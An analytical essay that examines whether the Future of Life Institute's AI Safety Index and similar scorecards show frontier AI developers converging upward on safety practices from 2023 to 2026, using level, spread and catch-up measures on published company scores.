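# Do external safety scorecards show AI developers converging upward, 2023–2026?

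## The claim being tested and what upward convergence means

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Since 2023, several outside bodies have published safety scorecards, each rating a number of these companies on the same set of indicators. Some of these bodies repeat their ratings, so by late 2026 there is a short and uneven record of how the graded practices have changed.

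Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is one of the graded companies, claims that a company working carefully at the front of the field leads its competitors to adopt better practices. It calls this a "race to the top". Critics answer that competitors mostly ignore the careful company, or that competition lowers its standards to theirs. Each view implies something about how safety scores should change over time, but the implications overlap enough to make the views harder to tell apart.

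### The race to the top, as Anthropic describes it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the phrase before the company had a formal policy to attach it to. In written testimony to the US Senate, Amodei (2023) described the safety measures in Claude 2, released that July, as a contribution to a "race to the top" on safety, and hoped they would inspire others in the industry to raise standards further.

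The claim has had something specific to refer to since September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP was the first safety framework, a now-common type of company document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it will do when a model reaches them. Under the RSP, if a model could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, say by making a biological weapon, Anthropic must have stricter safeguards in place before it releases the model or trains a stronger one. Anthropic hoped that if frontier labs generally adopted such a scheme, competition would start to favour safety, because a company that wanted to keep scaling up its models would first have to solve the relevant safety problem.

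The announcement credits ARC Evals, an outside group that tests models for dangerous abilities, with originating the broader framework. That November, Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, likewise traced the idea to the Alignment Research Center and claimed only that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a policy. He wanted companies and countries to build on each other's versions, and called the policies a prototype for regulation. Anthropic's list of values, in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, states more bluntly that the company wants to set the industry's bar for safety and security and "drive others to do the same".

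In February 2026, when it announced the third version of the RSP, Anthropic (2026) judged that the part of its plan meant to encourage a race to the top had worked. It described this race as a dynamic in which companies have incentives "to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". It reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first RSP, that some companies had built filters against bioweapon misuse similar to its own, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require published frameworks. Other parts of the plan had gone less well. The thresholds were too ambiguous to make a convincing public case that a danger had arrived, US federal action on safety had barely begun, and the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build alone.

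The evidence that Anthropic influenced its peers is that it published first and others followed. That order is equally consistent with ARC Evals, or governments preparing for the November 2023 summit, having prompted all three companies to act, with Anthropic the quickest. The evidence also concerns the existence of documents more than their content. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, but the count gives thin and thorough frameworks equal weight. Scorecards at least try to grade the frameworks' content.

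Amodei restated the strategy in the autumn of 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the aim was to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei answered a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. One was to hold back the general release of its Mythos-class models from February until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. He wrote that by example "we can raise the bar for the entire industry", but only from a position at the frontier. The nine decisions are mostly evidence of how Anthropic itself acted, while the claim is about what other companies did next.

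Read literally, raising the bar means a higher standard everywhere, whether or not the gaps between companies shrink. If Anthropic improves as fast as the companies it inspires, the gaps stay the same. "Drive others to do the same" suggests something stronger, that followers close in on the standard. Upward convergence means that the average rises and the gaps shrink. This is the stricter reading of the claim, and a parallel rise would be a partial success.

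### No effect, or a race to the bottom

Few people hold the strongest alternative view, that a careful leader has no effect on other developers. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, comes closest to arguing that the effect is weak. In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, Adler (2025) grants that competition produces some safety. If customers complain about an unreliable model and one company finds a fix, its rival has to find one quickly too. But he argues that competition does not solve the "adoption problem" of getting every relevant developer to behave safely enough, and points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic's. His argument is a reason to look at the lowest scores, since the average can rise while the least careful company does nothing.

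However, scores could rise even if the leader had no influence. A new law, a public scandal or pressure from large customers could push every company upward. A rising average alone is therefore consistent with both the no-effect view and Anthropic's.

The race to the bottom starts because safeguards take staff, computing power and time, and a company that adopts them may lose ground to one that does not. Each company therefore has a reason to do less than it would if all were bound by the same rules. Amodei accepts this mechanism in his September essay, where he writes that a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives, makes AI's risks more acute. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a bleaker passage from an earlier essay, in which he says the money at stake makes it very hard for civilisation to restrain AI at all.

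The third version of the RSP rests partly on the same reasoning. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic argued some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, since otherwise it would fall behind and less responsible developers would take the lead. It therefore moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and dropped its commitment to pause when it could not meet its own requirements, but kept the safeguards already in force. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, maintains in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic always had this option, because earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

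Williams and Freund worry that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on the RSP may now cite its revision as an excuse to weaken their own. The leading developer would then be influencing others, but in the wrong direction. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) already finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. This is consistent with a race to the bottom, but also with each company deciding for itself that the promise was unrealistic.

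In the new RSP, however, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards where it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. Anthropic may therefore end up following a competitor, so a test that assumes Anthropic always leads could miss part of the effect.

### The scorecards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index just mentioned. FLI lists the other main efforts in its survey of related work. SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an individual researcher, has run two sites that evaluate how developers work to avert catastrophic risks. A Stanford centre compiles a transparency index, which supplies the earliest baseline.

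| Scorecard | Publisher | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models | First editions October 2023 and May 2024 |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | 2024, summer 2025, December 2025, July 2026 |
| Ratings of safety frameworks | SaferAI | Latest update July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch; AI Safety Claims | Zach Stein-Perlman | Latest updates September 2025 |

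These publishers are not neutral. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wants a race to the top. Its president, Max Tegmark, used that phrase to promote its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which includes advice for each company on how to improve its future score "with relatively modest effort". A company may therefore improve because of the scorecard alone, without any influence from Anthropic's example.

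### Level, spread and catch-up

Economists faced the same measurement problem when they asked whether poor countries were catching up with rich ones. In influential work from the early 1990s, Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin distinguished beta-convergence, in which poorer economies grow faster than richer ones, from sigma-convergence, in which the dispersion of incomes falls. Neither requires that anyone become better off. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, added that requirement in its concept of upward convergence, in which member states' performance improves while the disparities between them narrow.

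Carried over to scorecards, the definitions run as follows. Take n companies that a scorecard rates in both of two editions. Write xᵢ for company i's score in the earlier edition and yᵢ for its score in the later one. The level is the average:

L(x) = (1/n) · Σ xᵢ

The spread is the standard deviation around that average:

S(x) = √[ (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − L(x))² ]

Upward convergence means that L(y) is greater than L(x) and S(y) is smaller than S(x). Catch-up is the tendency of low starters to gain more, and the slope b of a straight line fitted to the gains measures it:

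yᵢ − xᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + eᵢ

Here a is a constant and eᵢ is whatever the line fails to explain for company i. A negative b means catch-up.

Suppose three companies start at 3, 2 and 1 on a four-point scale. The scores are invented.

| Later scores | Level (was 2.00) | Spread (was 0.82) | Slope b | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 2.8, 2.4 | 2.80 | 0.33 | −0.6 | Upward convergence |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 0.00 | −1.0 | Convergence without improvement |
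| 4, 2.5, 1 | 2.50 | 1.22 | +0.5 | Improvement with divergence |
| 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | −0.5 | Downward convergence |

The last row shows a race to the bottom. Its spread falls and its slope is negative, as in the first row, so only the level distinguishes the two. In the third row, the average rises by half a point although the weakest company's score does not change, which is the pattern Adler complains about.

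The set of companies has to stay fixed for scores to be comparable over time. If a newcomer with a score of 0 joins the original three, the level drops from 2 to 1.5 and the spread grows from 0.82 to 1.12, even though no company has changed its practices. This problem affects FLI's index, which covered six companies in 2024 and nine by July 2026. The grading scale also has to stay the same. A scorecard that only ranked companies against each other could never show a rising level, but FLI asks its reviewers to grade against absolute standards, so its index could.

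A fourth pattern can hide inside a falling spread. Economists speak of convergence clubs, or twin peaks: members of a leading group grow more alike while the rest stay behind. Call the leaders A and the others B, with shares p and q of the companies, and let G be the gap between the two groups' averages. The overall spread then splits into parts:

S² = p·S(A)² + q·S(B)² + p·q·G²

The two-group pattern holds when S(A) falls and G stays the same or grows. If four companies move from 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 to 3.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5, the level rises from 2 to 2.5 and the spread falls from 1.12 to 1.00, which passes the test for upward convergence. But the gap between the top pair and the bottom pair stays at 2 points. FLI's December 2025 edition described a "clear divide" between three leading companies and the rest, so any calculation on its scores should report G next to S. The line between the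 groups should also come from an earlier edition than the ones being compared, because anyone who draws it after seeing the final scores can nearly always find a gap.

### Why catch-up alone can mislead

Regression to the mean can make the laggards appear to gain the most even without a race to the top, so catch-up can mislead, though it is the most tempting of these measures. Francis Galton observed this effect in the 1880s, when he found that very tall parents tend to have children closer to average height. It also appears whenever someone measures a thing twice with error.

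A company's score depends partly on its practice and partly on luck, such as which reviewers graded it, what it happened to disclose before the cut-off date, and whether it returned a survey. Companies at the bottom of a table are there partly because of weak practice and partly because of bad luck. In the next round their luck is, on average, ordinary, so their scores rise, and the scores of companies at the top fall for the same reason.

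The size of the illusion is easy to work out. Let practice stay exactly as it is, let its true variance across companies be T, and let each edition add independent noise with variance N. The expected slope is then approximately

b = −N / (T + N)

If the true spread is 0.8 and the noise is 0.4, T is 0.64 and N is 0.16, so b is −0.2. A company that starts one point below another will appear to close 0.2 points of the gap even though neither has changed.

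The spread shows no such false trend on average, because noise inflates it by the same amount in both editions, to 0.89 in the example. But if a later edition measures more precisely, perhaps because more reviewers grade each company, the measured spread shrinks even if companies' practices haven't changed. Halving the noise to 0.2 would reduce it from 0.89 to 0.82.

Even genuine catch-up need not narrow the field. For a fitted line the two measures are linked exactly, with V standing for the variance of the unexplained part e:

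S(y)² = (1 + b)² · S(x)² + V

The spread falls only if b is negative and V is small enough not to offset its effect. Overtaking can also keep the spread from falling. If the companies at 3, 2 and 1 move to 2, 3 and 4, the level rises by one point and b is −2, but the spread stays at 0.82 because the lowest company has moved to the top and the gaps between scores are the same size as before.

### What the record would have to show

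For the scores to show that practice converged upward, they would have to rise and their spread narrow across a fixed panel of companies, with the lowest scorers gaining in absolute terms and the gap between groups closing. The rise should remain when Anthropic is removed from the panel, because a leader that improves alone also raises the average. It should also remain when any other single company is removed, because the panel is so small. It should continue over more than one pair of editions and appear in more than one scorecard. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators for one of its domains, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence. Changes in indicators, reviewers or evidence must be too small to explain the rise, and the scores must reflect what companies do, not just how much they publish.

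Even if the scores passed all of these tests, they would not show what caused the convergence. Crediting a leading developer requires evidence of norm-setting, meaning that others adopted a particular practice after the leader did and would not have adopted it otherwise. Dates and documents are better evidence of this than average scores. For example, Anthropic's third RSP introduced Risk Reports, regular public assessments of the overall risk from the company's models. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will copy them, but also note that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice call for broadly similar information from developers. If a rival starts publishing such reports, it may be following Anthropic or obeying the law, and its score will rise by the same amount either way.

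## How the FLI AI Safety Index produces its grades

Each edition of the AI Safety Index gives a company a letter grade in each of six domains and averages them into an overall grade. In July 2025, for example, Anthropic received a C+ in Risk Assessment, which covers how companies test their models for dangerous abilities. Much the same steps led to that C+ and to every other grade in the index.

### From evidence to letter

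FLI starts by choosing indicators. Risk Assessment had six in July 2025:

- whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities
- how openly it describes its methods for drawing those capabilities out of a model
- whether it runs trials with human participants to measure how much the model helps them cause harm
- whether independent experts review its evaluations
- whether outsiders can test the model before release
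- whether it pays people who report vulnerabilities

FLI wants indicators that have enough public evidence and reveal substantive differences between companies. The second criterion could hide convergence, because if every company adopted a practice, its indicator would no longer reveal differences and FLI would have a reason to drop it. FLI does not say that it has dropped any indicator for this reason.

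FLI chooses companies for the index mainly by how capable their models are. In December 2025 it included the developers of the ten best models on LMArena, a public leaderboard, and kept Meta for one more edition although Meta no longer had a model at that level. For July 2026 FLI also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and the French developer Mistral joined the index.

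FLI's staff then collect model cards (the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests), research papers, policies, executives' statements, benchmark results and press reports. They also survey companies about things few of them publish, such as whistleblowing policies and the internal use of new models. They put all of this into grading sheets, which have a table for each indicator and a column for each company. In the July 2025 sheet, FLI credited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with more than ten evaluations on chemical and biological weapons, described in a "high level of detail". OpenAI's o3 got "moderate", and xAI's Grok 3 got "none".

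Reviewers from outside FLI read the sheets and give each company one letter grade for the whole domain, from A+ to F. They decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The July 2025 reviewers praised Anthropic for running the only trial with human participants. But one complained that companies usually don't explain what a given test shows about a given risk. Others noted that the outside evaluators had signed non-disclosure agreements.

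FLI converts the letters to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A- and so on down to 0 for an F, and averages them. Anthropic's average for Risk Assessment was 2.5. The overall score is the plain average of the six domains:

(2.5 + 2.8 + 2.15 + 1.0 + 3.7 + 3.7) / 6 = 2.64

FLI does not explain how it converts scores back into letters, but the published grades are consistent with rounding down. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so 2.64 is a C+ despite being closer to a B-. Letters can therefore exaggerate small changes, so scores are better for comparisons over time. For example, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between December 2025 and July 2026 because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28.

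### What FLI cannot verify

FLI cannot check most of what companies tell it or publish, and it assumes that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also has trouble telling whether a company does little or just discloses little. For example, companies rarely reveal what they spend on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, so FLI instead looks at how they assess their models' cyber risks.

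The first survey, for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), asked about security in detail, including the number of cybersecurity staff and the budget for outside specialists who try to break in. Only two companies gave substantial answers, and FLI cut the survey from 85 questions to 34 for the next edition. The answers are also hard to check. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that later editions list as Z.ai, reported in 2024 that it watermarks its models' output, but FLI noted that the company did not seem to document this on its website.

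Disclosure can raise a grade by itself. In December 2025, FLI credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with progress for completing the survey and sharing details of their whistleblowing policies, though their employees may have had the same protections a year earlier. FLI concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.

### The four editions

| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Reviewers | Evidence up to | Companies that answered the survey |
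|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 6 | 7 | 27 November 2024 | xAI, Zhipu AI |
| July 2025 | 33 | 7 | 6 (5 from the previous edition) | 24 June 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | 8 (6 from the previous edition) | 8 November 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 37 | 9 | 7 (6 from the previous edition) | 3 June 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

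FLI's two-page summary of the July 2025 edition gives 34 indicators, but the full report lists 33. Only 33 is consistent with the December edition's total of 35, which FLI reached by removing two indicators and adding four.

Four reviewers served on the panel for every edition: the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, and Sneha Revanur, who heads the advocacy group Encode. Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh left after the first edition, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined in December 2025. Robert Trager joined in July 2026, when Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman were no longer on the panel.

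Each grade comes from fewer reviewers than the full panel, because reviewers grade only some of the domains. FLI says at least four reviewers graded each domain in 2024, and it required at least three in December 2025. It gives no figure for July 2025, but the published scores suggest that five of the six domains had fewer than three graders. Each letter grade converts to a number with one decimal place, so the average of two grades always has a 0 or 5 in the second decimal place. All seven companies' scores in those five domains fit this pattern, which would be very unlikely with three or more graders. The scores for the sixth domain, Existential Safety, include 0.67 and 0.23 and look like averages of three grades.

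If most July 2025 grades came from about two people, they are noisier than the grades in the editions before and after. That noise would make companies look further apart in July 2025 than in those editions, even if no company had changed. The fall in spread from July to December 2025 is especially suspect, because the December edition had only four and a half months of new evidence.

### Changes to the instrument

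In 2024 FLI lowered the transparency grade of companies that did not engage with its survey. This penalty applied to four of the six companies, including the three with the highest overall scores. The later editions describe no automatic deduction. Dropping it should have raised those companies' scores and widened their lead over the others.

The effect of switching to SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks is harder to judge. In 2024 FLI used eight indicators, including whether a company had set conditions for pausing development and whether it adhered to its own framework. In July 2025 FLI replaced them with SaferAI's four broad headings (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance) and gave reviewers SaferAI's assessment to work from. The new headings include measurable thresholds, which should lower scores, but they put less emphasis on pauses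 and adherence, which could raise them. The three companies that had frameworks in both editions gained between 0.48 and 1.10 points. Reviewers thought the frameworks were slowly improving, so some of this gain may be real. Since December 2025, FLI has used SaferAI's indicators but left all the scoring to its own reviewers.

In December 2025 FLI also added a structured account of Chinese law, standards and policy guidance to each relevant domain, so that reviewers could judge a company's evidence against the rules it operates under. The July 2025 grading sheets had contained only short notes on those rules. FLI had warned in July that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower Chinese companies' scores, because it rewards voluntary self-regulation and publication, while Chinese developers already answer to binding rules.

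The effect probably shows in the Safety Frameworks scores of companies that had published no safety framework. Such companies scored 0.35 in 2024 and 0 in July 2025. In December 2025 they were all Chinese, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.55 while Z.ai scored 0.88. Reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for its safety team and for a promise to make disclosures to regulators, but DeepSeek gained half a point without publishing anything that the domain is meant to grade. In July 2026 FLI acknowledged that the ratings of all three companies largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment. The adjustment may well be fairer, but in a comparison over time it looks like catch-up because it raises the scores of companies near the bottom of the table.

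FLI made several smaller changes in December 2025. It replaced two one-off tests of how well models resist attack, which it could not repeat on new models, with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. DeepSeek had done especially badly on such tests in July, so their removal probably helped it. FLI also added three indicators, which record whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice, the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and a statement written by FLI that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The Seoul indicator should raise scores, since all six companies in the first edition had signed. The superintelligence indicator should lower scores for almost any company trying to build such systems, and it means that companies now lose credit for disagreeing with the publisher of the index.

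FLI also began to show reviewers what the EU code requires in each domain, and in July 2026 it added laws from California, New York and Illinois. It tells reviewers to treat these requirements as context, not a grading rubric. Seeing them may still make reviewers stricter, because a practice that looked generous in 2024 looks ordinary once the law requires it.

In July 2026, FLI added two indicators to the Current Harms domain. One covers serious incidents involving a company's products and how the company responded, and the other covers military use of its AI. Both should lower scores, especially for companies with many users or defence contracts. These include the leaders, so the gap would narrow even if the other companies didn't improve. The reviewers criticised Anthropic over its military work, but its grade for the domain rose from C+ to B-, so either other evidence must have outweighed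 the new indicators or the reviewers gave them little weight. FLI had already graded military use in 2024, under Governance & Accountability, but left it out of both 2025 editions.

### Anthropic's rise from D+ to A-

The largest of these problems all affect one comparison. In December 2024 Anthropic received a D+ (1.63) for Transparency & Communication. Seven months later it received an A- (3.7) for Information Sharing, which replaced that domain. The two domains had little in common, so the gain of 2.07 points, on a scale that ends at 4.3, is not good evidence of a comparable change in Anthropic's conduct.

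| December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Leaders' statements on catastrophic risks; testimony to policymakers | Leaders' openness about extreme risks |
| Lobbying on safety regulation | Moved to Governance & Accountability |
| Stanford's transparency index | Dropped |
| Transparency of safety evaluations | Dropped |
| No indicator | Publication of system prompts |
| No indicator | Publication of the model's intended behaviour |
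| No indicator | Reporting under the G7's Hiroshima process |
| No indicator | Reporting of serious incidents to governments |
| Survey: automatic deduction for not engaging | Survey: one of six indicators |

Only the first row carries over, and FLI merged two indicators into one there. Several of the new indicators favored Anthropic. FLI credited only Anthropic and xAI with publishing their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives its model. Anthropic also took part in the G7's voluntary reporting scheme. If Anthropic was already doing these things in 2024, the first list had no indicators for them.

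The size of the survey penalty is unclear because FLI calls it one "grade step" in the report and one "grade point" in the grading sheet. A step, such as from C to C+, is worth only 0.3 or 0.4 of a point. FLI's wording elsewhere suggests that it meant a full point. It describes a planned bonus for smaller companies as a third of a "grade step" in the sheet and a third of a "point" in the report, as though the two were the same.

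Anthropic answered the 2024 survey only by referring FLI to public information, and FLI's rules imply that it was penalized for this. If the penalty was a full point, Anthropic would have scored 2.63 without it, and the penalty would explain almost half of the later gain. If the penalty was one grade step, Anthropic would have scored about 2.0 without it, and most of the gain would remain.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not engaged with the first survey either, and they gained 2.12, 1.87 and 1.00 points in the domain. Of the two companies that had answered it, xAI gained only 0.07 and Zhipu AI lost 1.17. This pattern is consistent with the end of the penalty causing much of the change. Removing lobbying from the domain would produce a similar one, since reviewers in 2024 had criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing safety laws and had praised xAI for supporting one.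 Some of the improvement was probably real. For instance, OpenAI answered the second survey, and reviewers liked its detailed account of how its models should behave.

Lobbying can't fully explain Anthropic's grade in Information Sharing, which stayed at A- when FLI moved lobbying back into that category in December 2025. Anthropic answered the survey for that edition but not for the July one, which suggests that by then the survey had little effect on its grade.

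Anthropic's A- for Information Sharing in July 2025 may be one person's opinion. All seven companies' scores in that category are exact letter values, such as 3.7, 3.0 and 2.3. A single reviewer would produce this pattern automatically, while several reviewers would have had to agree on nearly every company. It is fair to infer that Anthropic compared well with its competitors on the July 2025 list, but the two grades don't show how much more open it became after 2024, and the change could have been modest.

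### An absolute standard and free weights

The work needed to meet FLI's absolute standards still depends on the date. In the 2024 rubric for Risk Assessment, a B required state-of-the-art methods, a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and a D meant assessments "insufficient to gauge risk levels". The state of the art advances, and tests that are sufficient for a weak model may be insufficient for one that can find and exploit software flaws unaided.

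Suppose a company's testing improves by one point between two editions, but its models also become dangerous enough that reviewers expect one point more. Its grade stays the same. That grade is correct, because the company's precautions are no closer to adequate, but readers can't tell from it that the company now does more. Adequacy is arguably more important to the public, but the claim that Anthropic leads other companies to improve is about what they do, so testing it requires measuring changes in their practices separately from adequacy.

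If reviewers' expectations rise equally for all companies, grades are biased downward but the gaps between companies stay about right. If expectations rise more for companies with stronger models, the leaders' grades are lowered most, and the gap narrows even if the companies' safety practices have not converged. This is a realistic possibility, because in 2024 FLI told reviewers that industry leaders and larger companies "should be held to a higher standard". By July 2025, however, FLI described the scales as ensuring consistent expectations regardless of a company's size. A reviewer who followed both instructions would have become more lenient towards the leaders, at least for a while. Even with these possible biases, flat grades are not evidence of hidden progress, because companies that had not improved could also receive them.

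Letting reviewers choose their own weights adds to the difficulty. FLI does this so that they can emphasise what they consider most critical, and with good reason, since fixed weights would let a company collect points on easy items while neglecting a crucial one. In July 2025, one reviewer gave more weight to how frameworks treat and govern risks, reasoning that understanding a risk is worth little if nobody has the power to act on it.

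Because reviewers choose their own weights, changing the reviewers also changes the weights. Suppose a company's framework deserves a 3 for identifying risks and a 1 for governance. A reviewer who puts three quarters of the weight on governance gives it 1.5, and one who puts three quarters on identification gives it 2.5. If the second reviewer replaces the first, the company's score rises by a full point even though its framework hasn't changed. In its limitations section, FLI acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency across reviewers and domains.

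Anthropic's grade for Risk Assessment shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell why a score changed. In July 2025 reviewers praised Anthropic for running a trial with human participants. In December FLI noted that the company's latest round of testing lacked one, yet its score for the domain rose from 2.5 to 3.18. Anthropic may have improved on the other five indicators, its survey answers may have revealed work that reviewers had not known about, or the larger group of graders may have been more generous. FLI keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid, so nobody outside can recalculate the scores using only the four reviewers who served throughout.

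## What four editions of the FLI index show

The fixed panel consists of the six companies that have appeared in every edition of the AI Safety Index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). FLI published December editions in 2024 and 2025, but on 2 December 2026 it still listed the July 2026 edition as its latest, so the series ends there.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
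|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.53 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.96 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.46 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.67 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.23 |
| Level | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 | +0.38 |
| Spread | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.74 | +0.24 |
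| Gap between groups | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.37 | +0.54 |

The bottom three rows and the averages, spreads, gaps and slopes that follow are calculated from the published scores and are not FLI's own figures. The gap is the average score of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind minus the average of the other three companies.

### A higher average and a wider spread

The companies' average score rose by 0.38 points between the first edition and the latest, about one step on the letter scale, such as from a D+ to a C-. But their scores also grew further apart, so the panel fails the test for upward convergence.

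Most of the improvement came early. The level rose by 0.32 points between December 2024 and July 2025, when FLI also made its largest changes to the indicators. In the following year it rose by less than 0.07.

Eight companies appear in both the December 2025 edition and the latest one, from July 2026. Seven of them lost points, and only Meta gained. The three leaders lost between 0.01 and 0.07, which means little, but xAI lost 0.52 and DeepSeek lost 0.55. The spread among the eight grew from 0.64 to 0.77, so their scores did not converge downward.

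The widening is mostly between the three leaders, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other developers. These three already had the highest scores in December 2024, so this grouping doesn't depend on hindsight, although OpenAI was then only 0.21 points ahead of Zhipu AI. The gap between the two groups now accounts for 86 percent of the variance in the panel's scores, up from 69 percent, while the spread among the three leaders fell from 0.34 to 0.27.

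Even among the leaders, only OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic, cutting the gap from 0.81 points to 0.38. Google DeepMind improved almost as much as Anthropic, which would fit a parallel rise, but its gap widened slightly, from 0.58 points in 2024 to 0.65 in July 2026.

### Low scorers did not catch up

From the first edition to the latest, a company that started one point higher gained on average 0.23 points more. If lower-scoring companies were catching up, this slope would be negative. With only six companies, the standard error is about 0.40, so the data can't rule out a flat line or even mild catch-up. Still, regression to the mean should have made the slope negative even without any change in practice, so a positive slope is poor evidence for the race to the top.

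The slopes between consecutive editions are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.11. The slope from July to December 2025 is negative only because of Z.ai, whose score rose by half a point in the edition that introduced the account of Chinese regulation. Without Z.ai, that slope is +0.06.

A company's starting score was a poor predictor of how its score later changed. OpenAI and Zhipu AI started 0.21 points apart and ended 1.40 apart. Meta and xAI started 0.10 apart, with xAI ahead, and ended 0.67 apart, with Meta ahead. More than half of the growth in the panel's variance comes from divergence of this kind, which the fitted line doesn't explain.

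Meta provides the strongest evidence that companies outside the leading group are catching up, because it is the only one of them whose score rose in every edition. It published a safety framework in 2025 and later added more detail on how it identifies risks. In 2026 it answered the survey for the first time, and FLI reports that reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. However, Meta has gained only 0.14 points more than Anthropic since 2024. It is still 1.34 points behind, and at that rate it would take well over a decade to catch up.

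xAI went the other way. In December 2025 FLI credited it with formalising and publishing its framework. Seven months later FLI listed no progress by xAI at all and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The company also failed to answer the survey for the first time. Reviewers criticised the reported mass generation of child sexual abuse material and the use of its Grok model to undress people in images, including minors. It would be hard to put the whole of xAI's fall down to the way FLI grades.

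### Who is in the panel

The result holds whichever company is removed. The level still rises by 0.27 to 0.50 points, and the spread by 0.16 to 0.33. Without Anthropic, the leader, the level of the other five rises from 1.08 to 1.43, so the improvement is not Anthropic's alone. Their spread nearly doubles, from 0.34 to 0.63.

Removing xAI and Z.ai can reverse this result. Without them, the level rises from 1.41 to 2.07 and the spread falls slightly, from 0.53 to 0.49. On these numbers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta converged upward. Their slope is −0.14, but random error of about 0.2 points in each score would be enough to produce it.

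I would not put much weight on this smaller panel, because xAI and Z.ai are the only two members whose scores fell.

Excluding companies because they did not improve makes a finding of improvement nearly circular. There could be a better reason to exclude Z.ai, which operates under Chinese rules that FLI has found hard to grade. But xAI is an American competitor of the other four and signed the same safety commitments in Seoul, so a claim about the entire industry has to cover it.

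The average across all rated companies, rather than the fixed panel, barely changed between December 2024 (1.25) and July 2026 (1.27). It rose to 1.40 in July 2025 and 1.56 in December 2025, then fell because the index had added DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which scored 0.47, 0.87 and 0.33 in July 2026. The fixed panel is the right measure of whether the same companies improved, but the all-company average of 1.27, a D, is more relevant to how careful the typical frontier developer is.

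Mistral disputes its rating. The company told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral develops open models, which users can download and modify.

### How far scores move by themselves

DeepSeek scored 0.37, 1.02 and 0.47 in three consecutive editions. It never published a safety framework or answered the survey. Its Information Sharing grade went from an F to a C- and then to a D- within a year. Some of the rise may have been deserved, since FLI noted in December 2025 that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and that the company had contributed to standard-setting. But DeepSeek's practices are unlikely to have nearly tripled in quality in under five months and then lost most of the gain.

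Part of the problem is the wide gap between the two lowest grades. A D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0, while other neighbouring grades differ by only 0.3 or 0.4. A reviewer's choice between a D- and an F therefore changes a company's score about twice as much as a choice between a B and a B-.

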